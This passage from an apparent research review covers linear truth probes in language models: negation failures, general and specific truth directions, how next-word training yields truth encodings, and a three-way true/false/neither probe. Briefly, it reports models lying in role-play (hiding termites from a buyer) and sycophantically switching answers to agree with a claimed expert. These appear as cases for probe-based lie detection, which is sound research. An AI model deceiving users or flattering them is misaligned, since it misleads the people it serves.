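Suppose, with invented figures, that D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that the change raises the second figure to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. Some of the actual results were:

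| Training text and type of probe | 13 billion parameters: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
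| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could almost reverse the models' true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. But the likelihood direction also had a large effect, even though it classified statements badly. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but suggested it might reflect the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish vocabulary statements. Their causal test therefore separates truth from likelihood less well than their classification test does. Repeating the causal test with negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation is −0.89, would be more informative.

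### Why probes fail on "not"

The earlier probes had already done poorly on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers then added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

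Contrast-consistent search was no more accurate, at 50% to 57%. In the model's last layer, the probe gave average scores of 0.97 to affirmative statements and 0.04 to negated ones, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which keeps the method's penalty near its minimum because the scores for a statement and its negation are extreme and add up to about 1.

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that better training data would not remove the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would get the same score as one that detected truth. Logical consistency cannot distinguish the two either, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is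 not add up to 1, just as they do for truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negation. They proposed that hidden states contain two directions related to truth:

h ≈ m + τ × G + τ × p × P

h is the hidden state of a statement, and m is the average hidden state for its topic. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, while P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

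The difference between true and false statements therefore lies along G + P for affirmative statements and along G − P for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly G + P. How well it separates negated statements depends on the product of the two directions:

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If they are equally long, the probe cannot separate negated statements at all. If G is longer, the probe works. A probe can therefore score below 50% on negated statements even if a general truth direction exists.

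Bürger and colleagues used the assistant version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to learn the direction G from affirmative and negated statements together. G accurately classified both kinds of statement on topics left out of the training data. The researchers found the same two-direction structure in three other models, including the base version of the same Llama model. A classifier that used G scored about 94% on new topics and 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in its training data.

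The classifier also recognised 95% of clear lies and honest replies in role-play, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites and tells the buyer it knows of no bug problem. The test covered only 104 replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand.

### Layers, instructions and harder statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four assistant models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters and found that the lengths of G and P vary between layers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle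 layers G was dominant.

As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified almost all negated statements between layers 4 and 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama 2. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth.

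The choice of layer doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even though they used hidden states from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, well past the middle. Their model was older and their probes were nonlinear, and either might account for the difference.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction that separated true statements from false ones was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple factual statements without the question, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance) when it was included.

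Probes did worse on harder statements. They almost perfectly separated true from false claims that two listed cities are both in a given country. For claims about how many of five listed cities are in a country, a probe trained on such claims had an AUC of 0.82, and a probe trained on the two-city claims had only 0.57. Performance also declined on harder arithmetic, where probes trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three.

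A probe can detect whether a statement is true only if the model has already computed this. If a model cannot count the cities without writing out its steps, its hidden states may not contain that information. Poulis and colleagues reply that the score of 0.82 shows that the hidden states partly encode whether the five-city statements are true, so the failure to transfer needs another explanation. But they did not compare the probes with the models' answers, and their harder factual statements were also longer.

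### General and specific truth directions

A probe trained on one kind of statement may fail to transfer to others even when the model has a general truth direction, because the training may not isolate that direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have many truth directions, some of which work for almost every kind of statement and some for only one.

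Their main experiments used the assistant version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They failed in two other situations, with an AUC of about 0.55:

- **Sycophancy.** The model first answered a science or maths question, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different one.
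- **Reversed expectations.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

With the labels reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes did neither consistently.

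Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the situations together, and it did well on each of them. They then removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions found this way worked in every situation. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that were accurate for one kind of statement and close to chance for the rest, so the same model contains both general and specific directions.

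The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to change this arrangement. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the assistant.

The general direction did less well in a test of causal use. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the log probabilities it assigned to a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the specific directions raised the log probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy, which doesn't help the model answer trivia questions.

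These effects are much weaker than those in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, but Marks and Tegmark asked models to judge a statement, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer a model preferred. A model might use a truth direction when judging a statement but make little use of it when recalling a fact.

### Truth, common belief and familiar wording

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, likewise concludes that probes probably detect an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. The claim that the Earth is flat can't separate the two, because it is common in text but most people reject it. A better test would use popular myths that a model correctly rejects when asked. A probe should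 classify these myths as true if it detects common belief and as false if it detects truth.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on standard sets of true and false statements, then applied them to answers that the models had written themselves. The probes' outputs did not always match the facts, but they helped predict whether a model would retract a wrong answer. This suggests that the probes detect something like the model's own belief. The result also fits Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. It links the signal to the model's behavior, although prediction alone does not show that the signal causes the retractions.

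How well a model's internal directions separate true statements from false ones also depends on familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of statements while keeping their meaning, so that they looked less and less like the model's training data. The separation became worse across four families of models. Familiarity alone cannot explain the results on negated sentences, where the more probable statement is often the false one. But a model may represent whether a statement is true when the wording is usual and fail to when it is strange, which limits what we can learn from a probe's output on an unusual sentence.

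The probes had no training on category mistakes such as "Riga is located in yesterday". Marks and Tegmark took one of their test sets from a collection with the labels "true", "false" and "neither", but kept only the true and false statements. A probe with two classes will still give the Riga sentence a score, but a score near the middle could mean either that the sentence is senseless or that the model lacks the relevant fact. This is one reason why Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train probes with a third class.

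## How training on next-word prediction can produce a truth signal

Next-word training doesn't label statements as true or false, so the truth directions in trained models need an explanation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that they arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that includes the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also include the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

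### What one false statement predicts about the next

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of writers are reliable and 20% are unreliable. Each statement by a reliable writer has a 5% chance of being false, and each statement by an unreliable writer has a 50% chance. Before a model has read anything by a writer, the chance that the first statement is false is:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14

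If the first statement turns out to be false, the chance that the writer is unreliable rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%. The chance that the second statement is also false is then:

0.29 × 0.05 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37

| Statements so far | Chance that the writer is unreliable | Chance that the next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% |
| One true | 12% | 10% |
| One false | 71% | 37% |
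| Two false | 96% | 48% |

If the second statement begins "The capital of France is", a model that ignores the first statement should give "Paris" a probability of 86%. A model that detects that the first statement is false should lower this to 63%, and its predictions will be better on average. This benefit depends on some writers making false statements more often than others. If every writer made them 14% of the time, knowing that the first statement was false would not help predict the second.

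Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false statements cluster in real text, using a collection of articles with labels for whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random.

This is weak evidence, because the labels don't measure whether the articles are accurate. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the collection in *MAVEN-FACT*, explain that annotators judged each event only from the article's own text. They labelled an event false if the article said it did not happen. An accurate report that a band cancelled its concert and never left home could contain two false events and no false statements. It is still plausible that false claims cluster, since some writers and websites are much less accurate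 than others.

### The toy data and the reward for tracking truth

In real text, unreliable writers may also differ in style and topic, and a model could use those differences instead of truth. Ravfogel and colleagues removed them by training small models on artificial data. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the data picks both at random. If the subjects were countries and the attributes capitals, two examples might be:

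| Kind of example | First subject | First attribute | Second subject | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | France | Paris | Peru | Lima |
| False | France | Rome | Peru | Cairo |

No token marks an example as true or false, so the only way to tell before the last token is to compare the first attribute with the one that usually follows its subject.

A model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first attribute can do no better than give "Lima" a probability of about ρ every time. If it uses the first attribute, it can give "Lima" nearly 100% in true examples and spread its probability evenly over all the attributes in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the average surprisal of the last token by:

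H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The reduction in prediction loss is 1 bit if half the examples are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and 0.01 bits if 99.9% are. Truth isn't part of the training goal, but in this data the goal rewards a model for tracking it. This refutes the claim that a prediction goal can never reward tracking truth, though it doesn't show how large the reward is in ordinary text.

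### How one layer separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer with a single layer, which is simple enough for people to interpret its weights. At each position, the layer averages contributions from all the tokens so far and adds the result to the hidden state. After training, the contributions followed a pattern:

- A subject adds its correct attribute and subtracts itself. France contributes "+ Paris − France".
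- An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. Paris contributes "+ France − Paris", and Rome contributes "+ Italy − Rome".

The terms for France and Paris therefore at least partly cancel out. The terms for France and Rome add up to "+ Paris − France + Italy − Rome", so the hidden state vector is longer after a false pair than after a true one.

A linear probe cannot use this difference yet, because the leftover parts point in different directions for different pairs. The transformer then normalizes each hidden state by dividing it by its length. Any part that was the same size in both cases is now larger after a true pair, because the model has divided it by a smaller number.

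Suppose that all the weights are 1. At the first attribute, the hidden state has a 1 for the token itself, a 1 that marks its position in the sequence, and half of each leftover part, because the layer averages over two tokens. (The position markers make contributions of their own, which this example assumes cancel out.)

| First pair | Leftover parts | Squared length | Position marker after normalization |
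|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | none | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71 |
| France, Rome | four | 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 | 1 / √3 ≈ 0.58 |

A probe could now separate true pairs from false ones using only the position marker, with a cut-off at 0.64. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for weights with this pattern, a linear probe can separate the two only after normalization.

Normalization also changes the model's prediction for the second attribute. After the sequence "France, Paris, Peru", the part of the hidden state that supports "Lima" is relatively large, so the model gives "Lima" a high probability. After "France, Rome, Peru", that part is smaller, and the leftover support for "Paris" is as large as the support for "Lima". The model therefore spreads its probability more widely, which suits an example whose last token is random.

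### Facts first, truth later

The researchers then let all the weights of a one-layer model change during training, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and data in which 99% of examples were true. Training had two phases:

1. **Memorization.** Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model learned nearly all the facts. It gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1, even when the first attribute was wrong.
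2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a wrong first one.

The order makes sense because a model cannot detect that Rome is the wrong capital of France until it has learned the right one. The delay was probably long because separating true from false examples helped the model little when only one in a hundred was false. With a higher share of true examples, the separation took longer to appear, but it still appeared when 99.9% were true. When every example was true, it never appeared in these fully trainable models.

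Small transformers trained on English sentences about facts, such as what field someone works in, went through the same two phases. The researchers joined true sentences to true ones and false sentences to false ones, so the result shows what training does if truth clusters in text. The experiment did not measure how much truth clusters in the text that real models learn from.

### Checks in pretrained models

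If real models infer how reliable a text is from its earlier statements, false statements should make them less likely to give a correct answer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. Steering the model along its truth direction tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

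The theory predicts the drop in probability, but other explanations are possible. A model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would also give wrong answers after a series of wrong answers.

The researchers looked for the two phases in saved copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave each copy groups of four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false. They measured how often the model's top choice correctly completed the last statement, how well a probe could tell whether the earlier statements were true, and how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's predicted probabilities.

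| Training step | Correct completions | Probe's AUC | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap in Pythia. The probe improved while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because a real model keeps encountering new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The results are consistent with the proposal that next-word prediction rewards tracking truth, but Pythia seems to compute the signal differently from the one-layer model.

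Other models do not improve as steadily. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo 3, a newer version of the open model OLMo. They showed each copy some obviously true and obviously false claims with labels, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury." During training, the models repeatedly switched between labelling claims by whether they were true and labelling them by whether they sounded true.

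### A signal about the fact or about its source

In the toy data, an example's two attributes are either both correct or both random. A probe that separates the two kinds of example could therefore be detecting either false statements or unreliable text. The Pythia probe has the same ambiguity, because it had to classify the earlier statements as a group.

An older theory is that models mainly represent the source of a statement. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful writers share features such as a formal style, and that models learn to recognise these writers as a group. They tested Alpaca, an early open assistant, on questions that invite common misconceptions. Using only the hidden states for the question, a probe could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Alpaca had not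 yet answered, so the probe must have detected something other than the answer's truth, such as the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on true answers to some of these questions. The share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The training answers contained little information that could help with the test questions, so the model seems to have learned which kind of writer to imitate.

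The toy data has no differences in style, so the model can judge a source's reliability only by checking a fact. The same is true of many statements researchers use to train truth probes. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is written in the same style as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", so a model would need to know where Chicago is to infer that the first statement comes from an unreliable source. Even if the signal is about the source's reliability, it can still depend on whether the statement matches the facts the model has stored.

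A signal about the source should change with the context, and some truth directions do. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They then gave the model a scripted conversation where the assistant promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones. Its ratings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the ratings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect on the ratings.

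These changes suggest that the direction partly reflects what the current speaker would claim. But a single estimate of the speaker's reliability cannot explain them, because that estimate should have changed the ratings for the science questions too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context had a less orderly effect in four models. Even text irrelevant to a statement considerably changed how true the probes rated it.

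The toy data also makes truth easy to identify, because the correct attribute is the most frequent one for each subject and the false ones are random. If unreliable writers all made the same false claims, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, a model could learn two sets of claims and a signal for which set a text uses, but only frequency would indicate which set is true.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* compared random and consistent errors by training small models on maths problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability shared between right and wrong solutions, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. With a consistent wrong rule, the right solution's share was 48.8%, just under half because the wrong solutions were slightly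 shorter. The share was 55.6% with one other consistent wrong rule, so consistency may not be the only factor.

### What the theory predicts for nonsense

None of these experiments tested nonsensical statements. The toy data has only one relation, like that between countries and capitals, so it cannot represent an attribute of the wrong kind. In the English sentences, the researchers replaced each attribute with another from the same relation, so a sentence could say that a physicist works in medicine, but not that a physicist works in yesterday. Ravfogel and colleagues mention this gap, noting that real text follows rules about which things can have a capital.

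The one-layer mechanism still makes a prediction. In the simplest version of the model, the weights start at zero, and a token's weights change only if the token appears in training. A token that never appeared would therefore contribute nothing. With the same figures as before, the results would be:

| First pair | Leftover parts | Squared length | Position marker after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
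| France, Paris | none | 2 | 0.71 |
| France, Rome | four | 3 | 0.58 |
| France, yesterday | two: + Paris − France | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Staakess, Marbate | none | 2 | 0.71 |

The senseless pair falls very close to the cut-off of 0.64, while the pair of invented names looks the same as a true pair. This mechanism detects conflict with stored facts, and Rome conflicts more than "yesterday" does because Rome belongs to another country. The calculation may not apply to real models, which were trained on text that contains "yesterday" many times and use a different mechanism.

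For real models, what usually follows nonsense also matters. A false claim about the moon landing makes other conspiracy theories more likely to follow. A category mistake might come from a poem, a joke, a linguistics textbook or garbled text, and the textbook's next sentence is probably true. To the extent that nonsense and falsehood are followed by different kinds of text, a model can predict better by representing them separately. But literal category mistakes may be too rare for the difference to matter much.

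No published experiment appears to have tested which of these happens. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how fictional and invented statements affect models' truth judgments, but its fictional examples, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", make sense. Researchers could test nonsense by adding a second relation to the toy data, such as nationality, so that some examples pair "the capital of France" with "British". They could then vary whether these senseless pairs appear next to false pairs or only next to each other, and check whether the model develops one direction or two.

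## Testing for true, false and neither at once

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no correct answer when a model lacks the relevant information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (EMNLP 2026) built a probe with a third answer, "neither", and tested it on 16 language models. The probe recognised almost all the "neither" statements, and the results suggest that these do not lie halfway between true and false in a model's hidden states. But every "neither" statement was a sensible sentence about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", so the experiments tested whether the probe could detect missing knowledge, not whether it could detect nonsense.

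### Truth relative to a model's knowledge

The labels "true", "false" and "neither" mean that a model's stored knowledge supports a statement, supports its negation, or doesn't support either one enough. The labels can therefore differ from the facts. "The city of Surat is located in India" is true, but its label is "neither" for a model whose training text never mentioned Surat.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind earlier probes:

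1. **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.** On this assumption, a statement that is less true is automatically more false, and a statement the model cannot judge has no place of its own.
2. **Human labels show what the model knows.** A label from an atlas shows where a town is, but the model may never have learned it.
3. **The signal is at the last token.** This may work for a statement on its own, but in ordinary text the last token often belongs to something else, such as the question "Is this correct?"

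### Three datasets with invented names

The statements cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Half of them, roughly, contain "not".

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers |
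| Word definitions | 2,469 | 2,531 | 3,500 | Dostab is a scencer |

The researchers used a program to generate 500 city names, then discarded those too close to real ones, leaving 219. In all three datasets, they paired invented names only with other invented names, so no statement puts a real city in an invented country.

The labels for true and false statements still came from reference works, so the second assumption partly remains. Half the real cities were chosen at random from places with at least 30,000 people, and a small model may not know where some of them are. The probe can abstain in such cases, but it is still trained as if the model's knowledge matched the reference works.

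The 16 models have about 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven are base models and nine are assistants, including two versions of Llama with extra medical training. All date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much larger models of 2026.

### Finding the informative tokens

The method is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole collection of items and the program has to work out which items justify it. Here the collection, or bag, contains the hidden states for all the tokens in a sentence. To train a probe for "true", the method follows these steps:

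1. Divide each statement into the part before the claim is complete, such as "The city of Riga is in", and the part that completes it, "Latvia." The models read from left to right, so the hidden states in the first part cannot reflect whether the finished claim is true.
2. Treat each true statement as a positive bag, and each false or "neither" statement as a negative bag.
3. Train a first linear classifier. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag, only the average score has to be high enough, because most of the tokens may carry no information about truth.
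4. Use this classifier to score every token in the positive bags. Keep the positive label only for high-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, and relabel all the others as negative.
5. Train a second linear classifier on the relabelled tokens. Its weights give the is-true direction.

The required average in step 3 comes from assuming that at least one token in a positive bag deserves a score of +1 and the rest deserve −1. For a bag of n tokens, the average is then:

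[1 − (n − 1)] / n = (2 − n) / n

An eight-token sentence therefore needs an average of only −0.75, so one informative token can be enough.

The researchers trained two more probes in the same way, one for "false" and one for "neither". Each separates its own class from the other two. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1, one for each label. Training requires knowing where each claim is completed, but classifying new text does not.

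### Prediction sets

The probe does not have to choose the most probable label. It uses conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of plausible labels and controls how often the set leaves out the correct one. For each label y, it computes a score from the label's probability and the highest probability among the other labels:

score(y) = [1 − (P(y) − highest other probability)] / 2

A low score means that the label fits clearly better than the other labels. The method computes this score for the correct labels of statements set aside for calibration, then uses those scores to decide which labels to accept for a new statement.

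Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 99 calibration statements and that the tenth-highest score among their correct labels is 0.60. A label for a new statement then enters the set if its score is 0.60 or lower. Two new statements might give these results:

| | True | False | Neither | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement, probability | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | |
| First statement, score | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.900 | false |
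| Second statement, probability | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | |
| Second statement, score | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.705 | true, false |

The probe gives an answer only when the set contains exactly one label, so it labels the first statement "false" and abstains on the second. Abstaining is different from answering "neither", which indicates that the statement's hidden states resemble those for invented names.

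With this cut-off, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, if the new statements come from the same kind of source as the calibration statements. Fewer than 90% of the probe's answers may be correct, because a set can contain the correct label without giving an answer. The set for the second statement does this if the statement is either true or false. The guarantee also does not cover a new kind of sentence, such as a category mistake, if the calibration statements included none.

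### Scores against prompting and two-way probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared their probe with several others, including the difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used and the two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues. These two-way probes learn only from true and false statements, so the researchers added conformal prediction and counted every abstention as "neither". They also prompted the models directly with a multiple-choice question that included options for statements the model could not judge.

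They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²)]

Here c is the number of correct answers, s is the number of statements, pₖ is how often the probe chose label k, and tₖ is how often label k was correct. Suppose there are 100 statements of each kind, and a two-way probe gets every true and false statement right but divides the "neither" statements equally between "true" and "false". Its MCC is:

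(200 × 300 − 30,000) / √(45,000 × 60,000) ≈ 0.58

A probe can thus get a respectable score without recognising a single "neither" statement. The average scores across the 16 models were:

| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means, two-way | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Three-way probe, answering every time | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
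| Three-way probe, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The third row is the fairer comparison, because the last row leaves out the statements that were hardest for the three-way probe to classify. On the city dataset, the probe abstained on between 9% and 19% of the true and false statements, depending on the model. All the probe scores are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best-performing layer of each model.

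The third class seems to matter more than using every token. An ordinary three-way classifier trained only on the last token did nearly as well as the full method when tested on last tokens. It did much worse on whole sentences, while the full method was almost unaffected. In one example with Llama 3, the two-way difference-of-means probe correctly classified a statement as false at its full stop, but classified it as true at a question mark later in the text.

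The three-way probe also worked on subjects it was not trained on, though less well. Without abstentions, a probe trained on word definitions had an average MCC of 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. One trained on cities scored 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word definitions, perhaps because city statements are so alike that a probe can rely on features specific to them.

### Confident answers about invented names

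The two-way probes failed mainly on the "neither" statements. These are the results for invented cities in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, as a base model and as an assistant:

| Method and model | "True" | "False" | "Neither" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the base model | 5% | 0% | 93% | 2% |
| Asking the assistant | 6% | 45% | 49% | 0% |
| Difference of means, base model | 7% | 66% | 27% | 0% |
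| Difference of means, assistant | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Three-way probe, base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Three-way probe, assistant | 0% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The same kind of probe classified most of the statements about invented cities as false in the base model and true in the assistant. Neither model has information about an invented city such as Staakess, so this difference is very unlikely to reflect beliefs about where the city is.

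A two-way probe measures position along only one direction. Suppose each of a model's hidden states consists of two numbers, and that true statements are near (3, 1), false ones near (−3, 1), and statements about invented names near (2, 8). A probe trained on the first two groups learns to use the first number and ignore the second. It then classifies the statements about invented names as true, with some confidence, even though their second number sets them apart from both groups. If further training of the model moved those statements to (−2, 8), the same probe would classify them as false.

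Letting the two-way probe abstain does not solve this problem, because it abstains only near the boundary between true and false. In the models that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested, statements that a model had no information about often scored far from that boundary. A strongly positive or negative score on a truth probe therefore doesn't prove that the model has any information about the statement.

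The models' own answers had a different weakness. The base version of Gemma 2 recognised most of the invented cities, but it answered "neither" for 39% of the true statements and 43% of the false ones. Many assistants tended to answer "false" for anything unfamiliar. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters called 86% of the statements about invented medicines false and only 1% "neither". The base version of Mistral never chose a valid option. By contrast, the three-way probe labelled at least 94% of the "neither" statements correctly in every model and every dataset. Even when a model called these statements false, its hidden states for them differed from those for ordinary false statements.

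### Steering along the is-true direction

To test whether the models use the is-true direction, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed the hidden state just before the end of a claim, for example at "in" in "The city of Riga is in". They added the direction in one run and subtracted it in another. Each time, they measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending and of a random sequence of the same length. Some invented figures show the calculation:

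| Change in log probability | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Latvia" | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Random ending | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The effect specific to the correct ending is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The researchers divided this by the amount of unexplained variation, to allow comparison between models, and ignored the sign. If the variation were 1.5, the result would be 0.4. They repeated the test for 48 combinations of model and dataset and found these effects at the stronger of two settings:

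| Direction from | Average effect | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Ordinary three-way classifier | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Three-way probe | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

The is-true direction from the three-way probe had almost three times the effect of the difference of means. Its advantage over Bürger and colleagues' method was well within the margin of error, so finding a direction that influences a model's output does not require a third class.

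The test's control is also weak, because a random ending is usually not a country. A direction that made every country more likely after "Riga is in" would pass, even if it boosted "Estonia" as much as "Latvia". Comparing the correct country with a wrong one would show whether the direction boosts the true ending more. The measure also ignores the sign, so it counts cases in which adding the is-true direction made the correct ending relatively less likely.

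The researchers did not steer the models along the is-neither direction, so the experiments show that a probe can detect the third signal, but not that the models use it.

### The angle between true and false

If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the is-true and is-false directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. In all three datasets they were less opposed than that. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also calculated the effective rank of the pair, which is 1 if both directions lie on the same line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It averaged 1.93 for the three-way probe and 1.73 for the ordinary three-way classifier. They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related but distinct features.

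That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because having a third class affects the angle between the is-true and is-false directions. Suppose that the average hidden states for true, false and "neither" statements form the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each direction points to its own class's corner from the middle of the opposite side. The angle between them is 120 degrees and its cosine is −0.5, even though true and false statements differ along a single straight line. An effective rank of 1.93 corresponds to almost exactly this angle, if effective rank has its usual definition and the directions are equally long.

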